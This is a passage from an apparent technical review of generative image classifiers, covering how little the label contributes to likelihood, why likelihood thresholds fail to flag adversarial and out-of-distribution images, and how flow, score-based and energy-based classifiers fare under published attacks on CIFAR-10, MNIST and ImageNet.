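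In base 2, these negative log-probabilities are code lengths, the number of bits an ideal compressor based on the model would need. Specifying one of ten equally likely classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so at 3.5 bits per dimension, which is typical of the models below, it takes about 10,750 bits. The label's 3.3 bits are about 0.03% of that, or 0.001 bits per dimension, which is lost when papers round their results to two decimal places.

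A model that confidently picks the wrong class, giving the true one a probability of 10⁻⁵, needs 16.6 bits to encode the label, five times as many as a model that ignores the label. This number has no upper limit, so a model that is unsure of the class does better by keeping its class densities close together.

*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) calculated that an ImageNet label, one of 1,000, supplies only about 0.003 bits per pixel value for a 32 by 32 image. Adding the label made the generated pictures look much better but hardly changed the likelihood. In *PixelCNN++* (2017), Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues trained an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the pixels above it and to its left. The model used 2.92 bits per dimension to encode CIFAR-10 images without the label and 2.94 with it. They attributed the increase to overfitting, which added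 about 60 bits per image, far more than the label could have saved.

Most of the bits describe local detail. When Salimans and colleagues limited the model's input to a window 15 pixels wide and 8 high, it still reached 3.03 bits per dimension, although its samples had no overall structure. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) reported that, of the about 3.75 bits per dimension needed to encode a CIFAR-10 image, 1.97 described distortions too small to see, typically about one level on the 0 to 255 scale.

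### One flow model, trained in three ways

Fetaya and colleagues tested the argument on normalizing flows based on Glow, an existing image generator. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. It gives an exact likelihood:

log p(x|y) = log p(z|y) + log |det J|

J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the image. Each coupling layer leaves some of its inputs unchanged and uses them to scale and shift the others, which makes the determinant easy to compute. Since the likelihood is exact, the results cannot be due to a loose bound such as the ELBO.

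Each class has its own Gaussian in the space of z. The determinant does not depend on the class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes, and the label depends only on which Gaussian gives z the highest density (with equally common classes). Fetaya and colleagues trained three versions:

- **Plain** training maximises log p(x|y).
- **Reweighted** training minimises −log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x), where D is the number of pixel values. Dividing by D shrinks the image term on CIFAR-10 to about 3.5 bits, close to the 3.3 bits that the label term costs a model that ignores the label.
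- The **split prior** assigns a small part of z to the class and puts extra weight on classification there. The rest of z is free to describe the image.

| | Plain | Reweighted | Split prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 56.8% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | 3.47 | 3.54 | 3.53 |
| MNIST accuracy | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| MNIST bits per dimension | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

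They added channels of random noise to the images to give the network more dimensions to work with, so these bits-per-dimension figures are not exactly comparable with those in other papers.

The increase from 3.47 to 3.54 amounts to about 215 bits per image, about 65 times the information in the label. Anyone choosing between the CIFAR-10 models by likelihood alone would pick the one that misclassifies 43% of the images. On MNIST, the label accounts for about 0.3% of the code length, ten times its share on CIFAR-10, and a model with plain training already classifies well.

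Fetaya and colleagues also tried to reduce the penalty for confident mistakes by replacing the Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions or allowing for a small chance that a label is wrong, but neither helped much. Adding the kind of adversarial training used for image generators made the flow very hard to train.

### The wrong label is almost as likely

Even a flow that classifies well gives an image nearly the same likelihood under the wrong label as under the right one. For the true class to have a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough for its log-likelihood to exceed every other class's by

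log C + log( (1 − δ)/δ )

With ten classes and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gap is 2.3 + 11.5, or about 14 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. (The paper's figure of "about 6" is the same gap in base-10 logarithms.) At 3.5 bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image is about 7,450 nats. A classifier can therefore assign 99.999% probability to one class even when the log-likelihoods for different classes differ by less than 0.2%.

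At that confidence the label term is already down to 0.00001 nats. Separating the classes further could reduce it by at most that much, so training creates almost no pressure to widen the gap.

Fetaya and colleagues calculated the likelihood of each test image under its true class and under the most probable wrong class, and plotted a histogram of each. The two histograms were nearly the same, because the difference between an image's two likelihoods was much smaller than the variation from one image to another. Wrongly labelled images therefore did not appear as outliers under the joint density.

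This is a problem for the deep Bayes paper's argument that a cat labelled "dog" should have an unusually low p(x, "dog"). That may well be true with perfect densities, since nothing limits the gap between the true likelihoods. In a trained model, though, an ordinary photograph of a cat may be about as likely under "dog" as many real dogs are. That also makes likelihood thresholds less effective at detecting attacks.

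### A small difference between two large numbers

An attacker who wants to change the label has to overcome a gap of perhaps 14 nats between two log-likelihoods of about −7,450. That is less than 0.005 nats for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The usual L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels out of 255. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, more than half of the code length goes to distortions of only one level. The attack can therefore alter the detail that dominates the likelihood but has little to do with the class.

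The attacker needs a change that affects the two likelihoods differently, so sensitivity to detail is not enough by itself. However, maximum-likelihood training on unaltered images does not directly prevent such differences on altered ones.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, classified images with a diffusion model, which is trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. They added noise to the test image, had the model predict that noise given each class, and chose the class with the smallest prediction error. The error varied far more with the noise drawn than with the class, and even thousands of separate draws per class were not enough to tell classes apart reliably. Using the same noise for every class solved this, because most of the variation then cancelled.

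*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses an autoregressive model that describes an image as a sequence of discrete codes, called tokens, from coarse to fine. Adding a little random noise to the features from which the tokens are computed changed 69% of the tokens and noticeably shifted the likelihood, although the decoded image looked almost the same. These results did not involve an attack, so they show instability but not how easily an attacker could exploit it.

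An ordinary discriminative network needs the same 14-nat gap between its scores to be 99.999% confident, so the small gap doesn't make a generative classifier weaker than a discriminative one. But it removes a reason to expect a generative classifier to be stronger, because the thousands of bits used to describe the image have little influence on the choice of class.

### Giving the label more weight

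*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues, 2020) explains geometrically why plain training fails. In a flow with one Gaussian per class, maximising log p(x|y) pulls each image towards the centre of its own class, but nothing pushes it away from the other centres. The log p(y|x) part of this objective does push it away, but the log p(x) part pulls it back equally, so the two cancel and the centres tend to collapse together. Giving log p(y|x) extra weight leaves a net push away from the other centres.

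Their CIFAR-10 results support this explanation. Plain training reached only 38% accuracy, and fixing the centres apart raised it to 60% at almost no cost in likelihood. Extra weight on the label term worked much better. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, used the same method on ImageNet, and Fetaya and colleagues repeated their own comparison with a version of PixelCNN++:

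| Model and dataset | Less weight on the label | More weight on the label |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | 25.5% at 3.05 bits per dimension | 85.8% at 3.34 |
| Flow, CIFAR-10 | 38.3% at 4.81 | 89.7% at 5.25 |
| Flow, ImageNet | 67.3% at 4.34 | 76.2% at 22.68 |

The last figure, 22.68 bits per dimension, is very poor for a density model. A model that treated every possible image as equally likely would score 8, because an uncompressed pixel value takes 8 bits. The ImageNet flow classifies almost as well as a standard network, which reached 77.4%, but largely because its training has become discriminative. Even the more moderate reweightings partly give up the idea behind generative classifiers, since the added term is the usual training objective of a discriminative classifier. Mackowiak and colleagues also reported that the immunity to attack seen on simple datasets did not carry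 over to ImageNet.

A gentler method is to fine-tune a trained generator by contrasting labels. Chen and colleagues raised the likelihood of each image under its true label and lowered it under a wrong one, both relative to the original model. This raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 83.3% to 88.7%. Without fine-tuning, combining the likelihoods of several slightly noisy copies of each image gave 88.3%, so unstable detail seems to have reduced accuracy about as much as weak use of the label. Using both methods gave 89.7%. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way to strengthen the label's effect when generating images, made classification worse. *MCLR* (2026) proposes a similar contrastive term for the same reason, that standard training can leave p(x|y) almost equal for right and wrong classes.

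The image term can also be reweighted. A diffusion model's likelihood is a sum over noise levels, and *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) found that the image generator Imagen classified more accurately with weights chosen by hand (68.9%) than with weights that give a bound on the true likelihood (62.0%).

### Do newer models escape the trade-off?

Some generative models now classify well without an added label term. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues reached 79.1% on ImageNet with a diffusion model trained only to generate images. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models on four image datasets and an autoregressive model on a text dataset. These classifiers beat discriminative ones on all five datasets when the test data differed from the training data, for example because the images came from a different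 hospital. On three of the five, they were also more accurate when the test data resembled the training data. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that a model of the whole input has to keep learning after it has found a shortcut to the label.

The improvement did not extend to ordinary test data, where the text model got 79.8% right, compared with 91.4% for a discriminative model of the same design and size. These tests used naturally occurring differences in the data, and robustness to those does not guarantee robustness to an attacker.

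The model in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, which is related to diffusion models, is the clearest exception to the trade-off. It reached 95.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension, better on both measures than the flows of Fetaya and colleagues. A discriminative network was only slightly more accurate, at 95.42%. The model used a single network with the label as an extra input, because training a separate model for each class, as ABS does, was unstable and led to overfitting. Its accuracy shows that good classification is possible even though the label accounts for little of the likelihood, which makes it harder to learn. High accuracy did not make the model robust, however, as PGD at the usual limit of 8/255 fooled it on every image tested.

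## Why a likelihood threshold fails to catch attacked images

A generative classifier that mislabels an attacked image could still be safe to use if it then rejected the image as improbable. The off-manifold conjecture depends on this rejection. In theory, even a nearly perfect density model may fail to reject attacked images. In practice, the likelihood of a photograph depends mostly on how much fine detail it contains.

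### A counterexample made of balls and shells

Fetaya and colleagues constructed a dataset with two equally common classes in d dimensions:

- Class 0 almost always lies in a thin shell, at a distance between 1 and 1 + Δ from the centre. With a small probability λ₁, it lies in the ball of radius 1 inside that shell.
- Class 1 almost always lies in a more distant shell, between 2 and 3 from the centre. With an even smaller probability λ₂, it lies in the same inner ball.

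All positions within each region are equally likely. The model describes class 1 perfectly. For class 0, it spreads probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ, without distinguishing the inner ball from the thin shell.

This hardly looks like a mistake, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Take d = 784, as for MNIST, with Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁸. The inner ball then fills only 1.1⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻³³, of the larger ball. These are the densities inside the inner ball, in units of one over its volume:

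| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Probability of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 99.99% |
| Model | 4 × 10⁻³³ | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The model gets the inner ball completely wrong, but genuine inputs are so rare there that it misclassifies only about one input in 20,000. The KL divergence from the data to the model is also tiny:

½ [ λ₁ log( λ₁ / (4 × 10⁻³³) ) + (1 − λ₁) log(1 − λ₁) ] ≈ 0.003 nats

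In the other direction it is about 0.00005 nats.

Nearly half of all inputs lie in the thin shell, where the model is right and fully confident. An attacker can move any of them into the inner ball with a change of at most 0.1, while two random points in the shell are about 1.6 apart. After this change, the true class is still 0, but the model is almost certain of class 1. The model also assigns the input about 3 × 10²⁴ times its original density, so a threshold that rejects low densities accepts it.

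The example shows a gap in the usual argument for generative classifiers. Confident errors that escape detection must have a high density, so they can fill only a small volume. This does not imply that few inputs are close to them, because in high dimensions the region within Δ of a small volume can be vastly larger than the volume itself.

Fetaya and colleagues proved that such a dataset and model exist for any Δ and any level of KL divergence, however small, if the dimension is high enough. A low KL divergence alone therefore cannot provide a general guarantee. The concentric spheres example of Gilmer and colleagues did not establish this, because its classes never overlap and a model that puts any probability on the wrong sphere has an infinite KL divergence in one direction.

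Fetaya and colleagues chose the geometry in their proof by hand, so the proof does not show that models trained on images fail in this way. They also left open whether the data or the model causes such attacks. Their example assumes a threshold that rejects only low densities. The attacked inputs have a much higher density than almost any genuine input, so a detector that also rejected unusually high densities would catch them.

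### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Fetaya and colleagues attacked their trained reweighted and split-prior flows, which classify about 99% of MNIST and 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The detector rejected any image whose negative log-likelihood exceeded 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST or 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST threshold accepted every unaltered test image, while the CIFAR-10 threshold accepted only 78.6%, which is stricter than most users would tolerate.

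Even the strict threshold lets an attacker lower an image's likelihood considerably. The reweighted flow needs 3.54 bits per dimension for the average CIFAR-10 image, so the code length of such an image can grow by about 1,400 bits before the detector rejects it. By comparison, the gap between the right and wrong labels may be only about 14 nats, or 20 bits.

They used two attacks and adapted both to the detector. To the Carlini-Wagner attack they added a penalty, following a method that Carlini and Wagner had proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017):

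max( 0, −log p(x′) − T )

The penalty is zero when the image x′ passes the detector's threshold T. In the boundary attack, "non-image" is an extra class, so every step must end at an image that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong. The attack normally starts from noise, which the detector rejects, so this version starts from a real image of another class.

These are the results for the reweighted flow, with L2 limits of 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 on CIFAR-10. The "undetected" columns give the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector:

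| Attack | MNIST: misclassified | MNIST: undetected | CIFAR-10: misclassified | CIFAR-10: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, ignoring the detector | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Boundary, ignoring the detector | 82% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted | 100% | 17% | 99% | 6% |
| Boundary, adapted | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The split-prior flow did about the same under the adapted attacks. The changes to the CIFAR-10 images were tiny. An L2 norm of 33/255, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by less than one level out of 255.

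The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from the original image and uses gradients to balance the size of the change, the wrong label and the likelihood. The boundary attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and passes the detector, so it only has to move closer to the original while keeping both properties. Its success shows that undetected adversarial examples existed for every CIFAR-10 image attacked, although the Carlini-Wagner attack failed to find most of them. Testing with the gradient attack alone would therefore have made the detector appear to work.

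The 0% on MNIST is not evidence of robustness either. The ordinary boundary attack found undetected adversarial examples for 43% of the images, although it does nothing to avoid detection. The adapted version found none because it is not allowed to pass through any image that the detector rejects. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that such images lie between the classes and block the attack on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

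### Blending images from two classes

They checked this by blending pairs of real images from different classes:

x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades from the first image to the second. A good density model should give the blends in the middle a low likelihood, since they show neither object properly. The classifier labelled both original images in each pair correctly, and both passed the detector.

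On MNIST, the likelihood fell for blends of two digits, and the classifier became less confident. Only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had a path on which all 100 blends tested stayed above the detection threshold. On CIFAR-10, every blend stayed above the threshold for all 1,179 pairs. These blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs, and the predicted class changed smoothly from one photograph's class to the other's.

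A likely reason is that blending lowers contrast. If two unrelated photographs have the same pixel variance, an equal blend of them has half that variance, so it is smoother and easier to predict. However, a blend of two digits contains grey strokes, which are rare in MNIST.

CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify than MNIST, which might have explained the difference. To rule this out, Fetaya and colleagues made background-MNIST, which keeps the digits but replaces the black background with grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs. The pixels that identify the digit are the same as before. They also blurred the backgrounds by different amounts to control how much detail the model had to describe:

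| | MNIST | Strong blur | Slight blur | No blur | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| Bits per dimension | 1.10 | 1.67 | 3.30 | 4.58 | 3.53 |

With unblurred backgrounds, the model classified almost as well as on MNIST, but as on CIFAR-10, its likelihoods did not drop for blends of images from different classes. Fetaya and colleagues concluded that the problem is variation unrelated to the class. The average image of a digit class predicts most pixels of a new example well, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat does not determine the cat's position, pose or surroundings. They did not report attacks on background-MNIST, so the experiment explains the results for blends better than those for attacks.

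### House numbers that look more likely than the training images

Even without an attacker, likelihood can fail to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from a different source than the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, at 2.39 bits per dimension compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). The difference is about 3,300 bits per image, a thousand times the 3.3 bits needed to specify one of ten class labels.

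A model trained on Fashion-MNIST also assigned higher likelihood to MNIST digits than to Fashion-MNIST images, and models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet did the same with house numbers. Autoregressive models and variational autoencoders had the same problem. In the reverse direction, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. Averaging five separately trained flows, much as a Bayesian neural network averages over its weights, changed almost nothing.

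Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result mathematically for flows that stretch space equally everywhere. If the two datasets have the same average image, then approximately

mean log p(SVHN) − mean log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (v_c,CIFAR − v_c,SVHN)

Here c runs over the three colour channels, v_c is the total pixel variance in channel c, σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian, and α_c depends on the flow's weights. CIFAR-10 has the larger variance in every channel, by 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5, so the right-hand side is positive whatever the weights are. The house-number images "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with about the same mean and less variance. The formula also predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey will raise an image's likelihood, and this happened for both datasets.

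### Complexity and local detail

An image's variance is one sign of its complexity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured complexity by the size of the file that a lossless compressor such as PNG produced from the image. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9 across a dozen datasets. Used as a detector, the compressor alone would have performed about the same as the generative model. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, which changed only its complexity, the likelihood rose steadily.

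A short identity shows why this can happen. For images from any source Q, the average code length under a model is

E_Q[ −log p(x) ] = H(Q) + KL( Q ‖ p )

The entropy H(Q) is the shortest average code length that any model could achieve, and the KL term is the extra length added by using the wrong model. A simple dataset can have such low entropy that the sum of the two terms is lower than for the training data, even when the KL term is large. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem made this argument in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021). A likelihood threshold is applied to the sum, although only the KL term shows that the data are unfamiliar.

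The way flows learn makes this worse. Training rewards a flow's coupling layers for scaling pixels by a large factor. This raises the likelihood only if the layer's shift cancels most of each pixel's value, so the layer has to predict the pixel from the others. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST and found that it predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as well, although its training data contained no digits. It mainly used neighbouring pixels, which have similar colours in almost any picture. The flow did not learn to tell the datasets apart from maximum likelihood alone, but it did when Kirichenko and colleagues trained it explicitly for that purpose.

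Diffusion models have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects the low-noise terms of the ELBO, which describe the finest detail.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proved that likelihood is the best possible detector if the out-of-distribution images are uniformly distributed. That condition helps to explain the mixed results. Almost every image drawn uniformly is noise, and Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood separates noise from photographs perfectly. Images of house numbers and images chosen by an attacker are far from uniformly distributed, so the proof doesn't cover them.

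### Corrections to the likelihood

One repair divides out the part of the likelihood that any image would share. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second, "background" model on images in which they had replaced a random share of the pixel values, usually 10% to 20%. The damage destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics. Their score is

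log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Both models describe plain background about equally well, so its contribution largely cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, and guessing gives 0.5. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and house numbers as the OOD images, using the ratio instead of the likelihood alone raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931.

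Serrà and colleagues used the compressor as the background model, by subtracting the compressed size from the code length, so no second model had to be trained. Their results for models trained on CIFAR-10 show where the correction helps:

| OOD images | Glow: likelihood | Glow: corrected | PixelCNN++: likelihood | PixelCNN++: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
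| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size and style as CIFAR-10, but of different kinds of object. With PixelCNN++, the corrected score is hardly better than guessing at telling the two apart. This suggests it would also be poor at detecting attacks, because an attacked photograph resembles the original far more closely than a CIFAR-100 image resembles a CIFAR-10 one.

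The other main repair also rejects images whose likelihood is too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, started from a property of Gaussians in d dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations away from it. A point at the centre is therefore suspicious, despite its high density. Their test accepts a batch of M images if

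| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the average code length of the training images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of batches of two. For CIFAR-100, it detected only about 20% of batches even when they contained 150 images. For a model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images coincided with those of the faces, so no threshold on them could have worked.

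Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) supports a version of the typicality account, in which simple images have a high density but so little volume around them that the model almost never generates them. It adds a second threshold, on the number of directions in which the model's images can vary near the input. Others, according to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), blame errors in the learned density. If so, a better model might solve the problem, although by the entropy identity a small remaining error could still cause it for very simple images.

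### The corrected scores under attack

These corrections are meant for images of things the model was not trained on. An adversarial example has the same background and almost the same complexity as the original photograph, which already has a typical likelihood. The attacker only has to keep the score within its normal range while changing the predicted label. Most of the corrected scores are also differentiable, so an attack can include them in its objective.

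Simple manipulations defeat the typicality test. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) doubled the contrast of the house-number images, and their likelihoods under a CIFAR-10 model then matched those of CIFAR-10 itself. This required no knowledge of the model's weights. They also rescaled an OOD image's latent vector z to the typical length √d, and the flow turned it back into a similar-looking picture. They found that such manipulation affects likelihood ratios as well. The changes are often visible, so these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, but they show that an attacker needs little control over the image to set the score.

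Gradient attacks can move the likelihood in either direction. Choi, Jang and Alemi noted in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) that FGSM can give an out-of-distribution input an extremely high likelihood, or a real image a low one with no visible change. Their proposed fix averages the log-likelihood over several models and subtracts its variance. Ren and colleagues obtained an AUROC of only 0.221 when they used it to distinguish Fashion-MNIST from MNIST, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its published results.

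An attacker who wants to cause false alarms can lower the likelihood of real images. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) describes small changes to images that do this on both Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow. Adversarial training made the flows more resistant but lowered the likelihood of unaltered images. A hybrid form of the training avoided this drop.

More recent detectors use the features of a trained classifier instead of the density of pixels. Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class and subtracts their distance from the data as a whole, much like a likelihood ratio between two Gaussians. *HALO* (2025) reports that an attack not designed for this score still reduced its AUROC significantly. Tramèr and colleagues had likewise evaded the detector on the VGG version of GBZ by matching features.

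Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *USAD* that a detector built on diffusion models is also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Their alternative tests whether a batch of inputs differs from a reference set of unaltered images by comparing how widely the classifier's features are spread and how they respond to added noise. With L-infinity changes of 4/255, it detected almost every batch of ten attacked images. They report that it also withstood their own adaptive attack, though attacks by other researchers would be a better test. The method cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial, and a harmless change in the kind of images it receives can trigger a false alarm.

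## Flow, score-based and energy-based classifiers under attack

Likelihood thresholds are a poor defence, so a generative classifier has to label attacked images correctly without them. Flows, score-based models and energy-based models all classify photographs better than analysis by synthesis did, so researchers have been able to attack them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Where some robustness remains, it may come from learning p(x|y), or from training on images altered by gradient steps, which can make a network robust whatever it is meant to model. If it comes from learning p(x|y), a good model trained only on unaltered images should resist attack too.

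### Flows with a weight on the label

Mackowiak and colleagues trained their ImageNet flow with the information bottleneck, an objective that Ardizzone and colleagues had adapted to flows. It favours features Z that contain a lot of information about the label Y and little about the image X, by minimising

I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

where I is mutual information. A flow is invertible, so Z contains everything about X and the first term is infinite, but adding a little noise to the images makes it finite. Apart from constants, the loss used in training then comes to roughly

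−log p(x)/D − β log p(y|x)

where D is the number of pixel values and a larger β trades likelihood for accuracy. The class Gaussians all have the same width, so the predicted label is the class with the nearest centre.

They attacked 200 test images with the Carlini-Wagner method, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class each time. The attack succeeded on every image, whatever the value of β. A second version of the attack also moved the image's likelihood towards the training median, to get past a two-sided typicality test. In the table, the size of the change is the average distance per pixel, and ResNet-50 is a standard CNN with a similar layout:

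| β | Accuracy | Size of change | Confidence in the wrong label | Detector AUROC | AUROC when also attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 0.016 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 0.014 | 100% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 0.009 | 72% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| ∞ (label term only) | 76.3% | 0.007 | 61% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 0.008 | 67% | – | – |

This tests the first explanation fairly cleanly, because the architecture stays the same while the weight on the image term varies. With no image term, the flow was as easy to fool as the ResNet. With the largest weight, the attack had to make changes about twice as large, so modelling the images seems to help a little.

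Even the factor of two may be too high. The attack required only a tiny lead for the wrong class, so the smallest successful change should leave the top two classes almost tied. At β = 1, however, the classifier was 100% confident in the wrong class for the attacked images. Between each attacked image and its original, there must be an image that only just fools the classifier, but it may be only slightly closer to the original if confidence rises very steeply at the boundary.

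The detector was more useful at β = 1, where an attack needed changes of 0.031 to evade it and the AUROC was still 0.75. At β = 2, the same attack made the detector worse than guessing. The attacked images had lower contrast, which raised their likelihood and offset the effect of the added noise.

### Attacks on a flow's likelihood

Pope, Balaji and Feizi, in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked the likelihood instead of the label. They first worked out the best attack on a single Gaussian. If the image is at the mean, the likelihood falls fastest in the direction where the data vary least. A change of length δ in a direction with standard deviation σ lowers the log-likelihood by δ²/(2σ²), so if σ is 0.01, a change of 0.1 lowers it by 50 nats. Photographs have many directions with little variation, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

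For Glow they used PGD with the likelihood as the objective. These are the average bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, with the L-infinity limit in levels out of 255:

| Limit | Standard training | Adversarial training | Hybrid training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

A single-level change adds about 8,900 bits to the code length of an image, hundreds of times the usual gap between the right and wrong labels. The attack did not try to change any label, but it shows how little maximum-likelihood training controls the density very close to the training images. The attack also worked in reverse, with changes of up to 8 levels raising the likelihood of pure noise images to about that of real photographs.

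The hybrid version was trained on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images, and its robustness came from this training procedure. In the Gaussian case, each round of adversarial training widens the distribution by a constant factor. This makes the likelihood less sensitive to changes to the input, but it also lowers the likelihood of real data.

### A better density model with no robustness

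The flows might have failed because they were not good enough, either as density models or as classifiers. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* tests this with a model that was good at both. A score-based model gradually turns images into noise and trains a network to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-density at each noise level. Following the score gives a smooth, reversible path from an image x to a noise vector x_T. The likelihood comes from a continuous version of the formula for flows:

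log p(x|y) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(x_t, t, y) dt

Here p_T is the density of the noise, f is the velocity along the path, and the integral adds up how much the space around the image stretches or shrinks along the path. The classifier follows a separate path for each of the ten classes and picks the class with the highest likelihood.

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues ran PGD on 216 CIFAR-10 images, using gradients they had checked against numerical estimates. Computing the gradients required second derivatives of the network, and one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a single GPU. Robust accuracy was 0% at both the L-infinity limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5.

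They also repeated the blending test of Fetaya and colleagues on 500 pairs of photographs. This model generally gave the blends a lower likelihood than the originals, but it still failed under attack. Giving blended images a high likelihood therefore can't be what makes generative classifiers vulnerable.

This is the strongest evidence against the first explanation. The model had high accuracy and a good likelihood, and it was trained with random noise but no attacks, yet it had no measurable robustness. ABS, also trained without attacks, did resist L2 attacks on MNIST. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. ABS relies on pixel distances, which are meaningful for digits but match human perception poorly on photographs. It also has only eight latent variables, whereas the score-based model's latent space has as many dimensions as the image. Either reason would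 mean that ABS is robust because of its particular design, which is consistent with its resemblance to a nearest-neighbour rule.

### The joint energy model

An energy-based model gives each image a number E(x), called its energy, and defines p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it for images. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, noticed that an ordinary classifier already contains such a model. If f_y(x) is the network's score for class y before the softmax, one can define

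p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z and p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x))/Z

Dividing the joint density p(x, y) by the marginal density p(x) cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax, so the joint energy model (JEM) assigns labels exactly as a discriminative classifier does. Unlike in a discriminative classifier, the overall level of the scores also sets the density of the image, though it has no effect on the label.

JEM's training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first part is ordinary classifier training. For the second, the model has to produce samples of its own:

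1. Start from a stored earlier sample or, 5% of the time, from random noise.
2. Take 20 gradient steps that raise p(x), adding a little noise at each step.
3. Change the weights so that real images become more likely and the samples less likely.

JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained the same network to maximise log p(x|y) instead, accuracy fell to 30.1%, so most of JEM's accuracy comes from the discriminative term.

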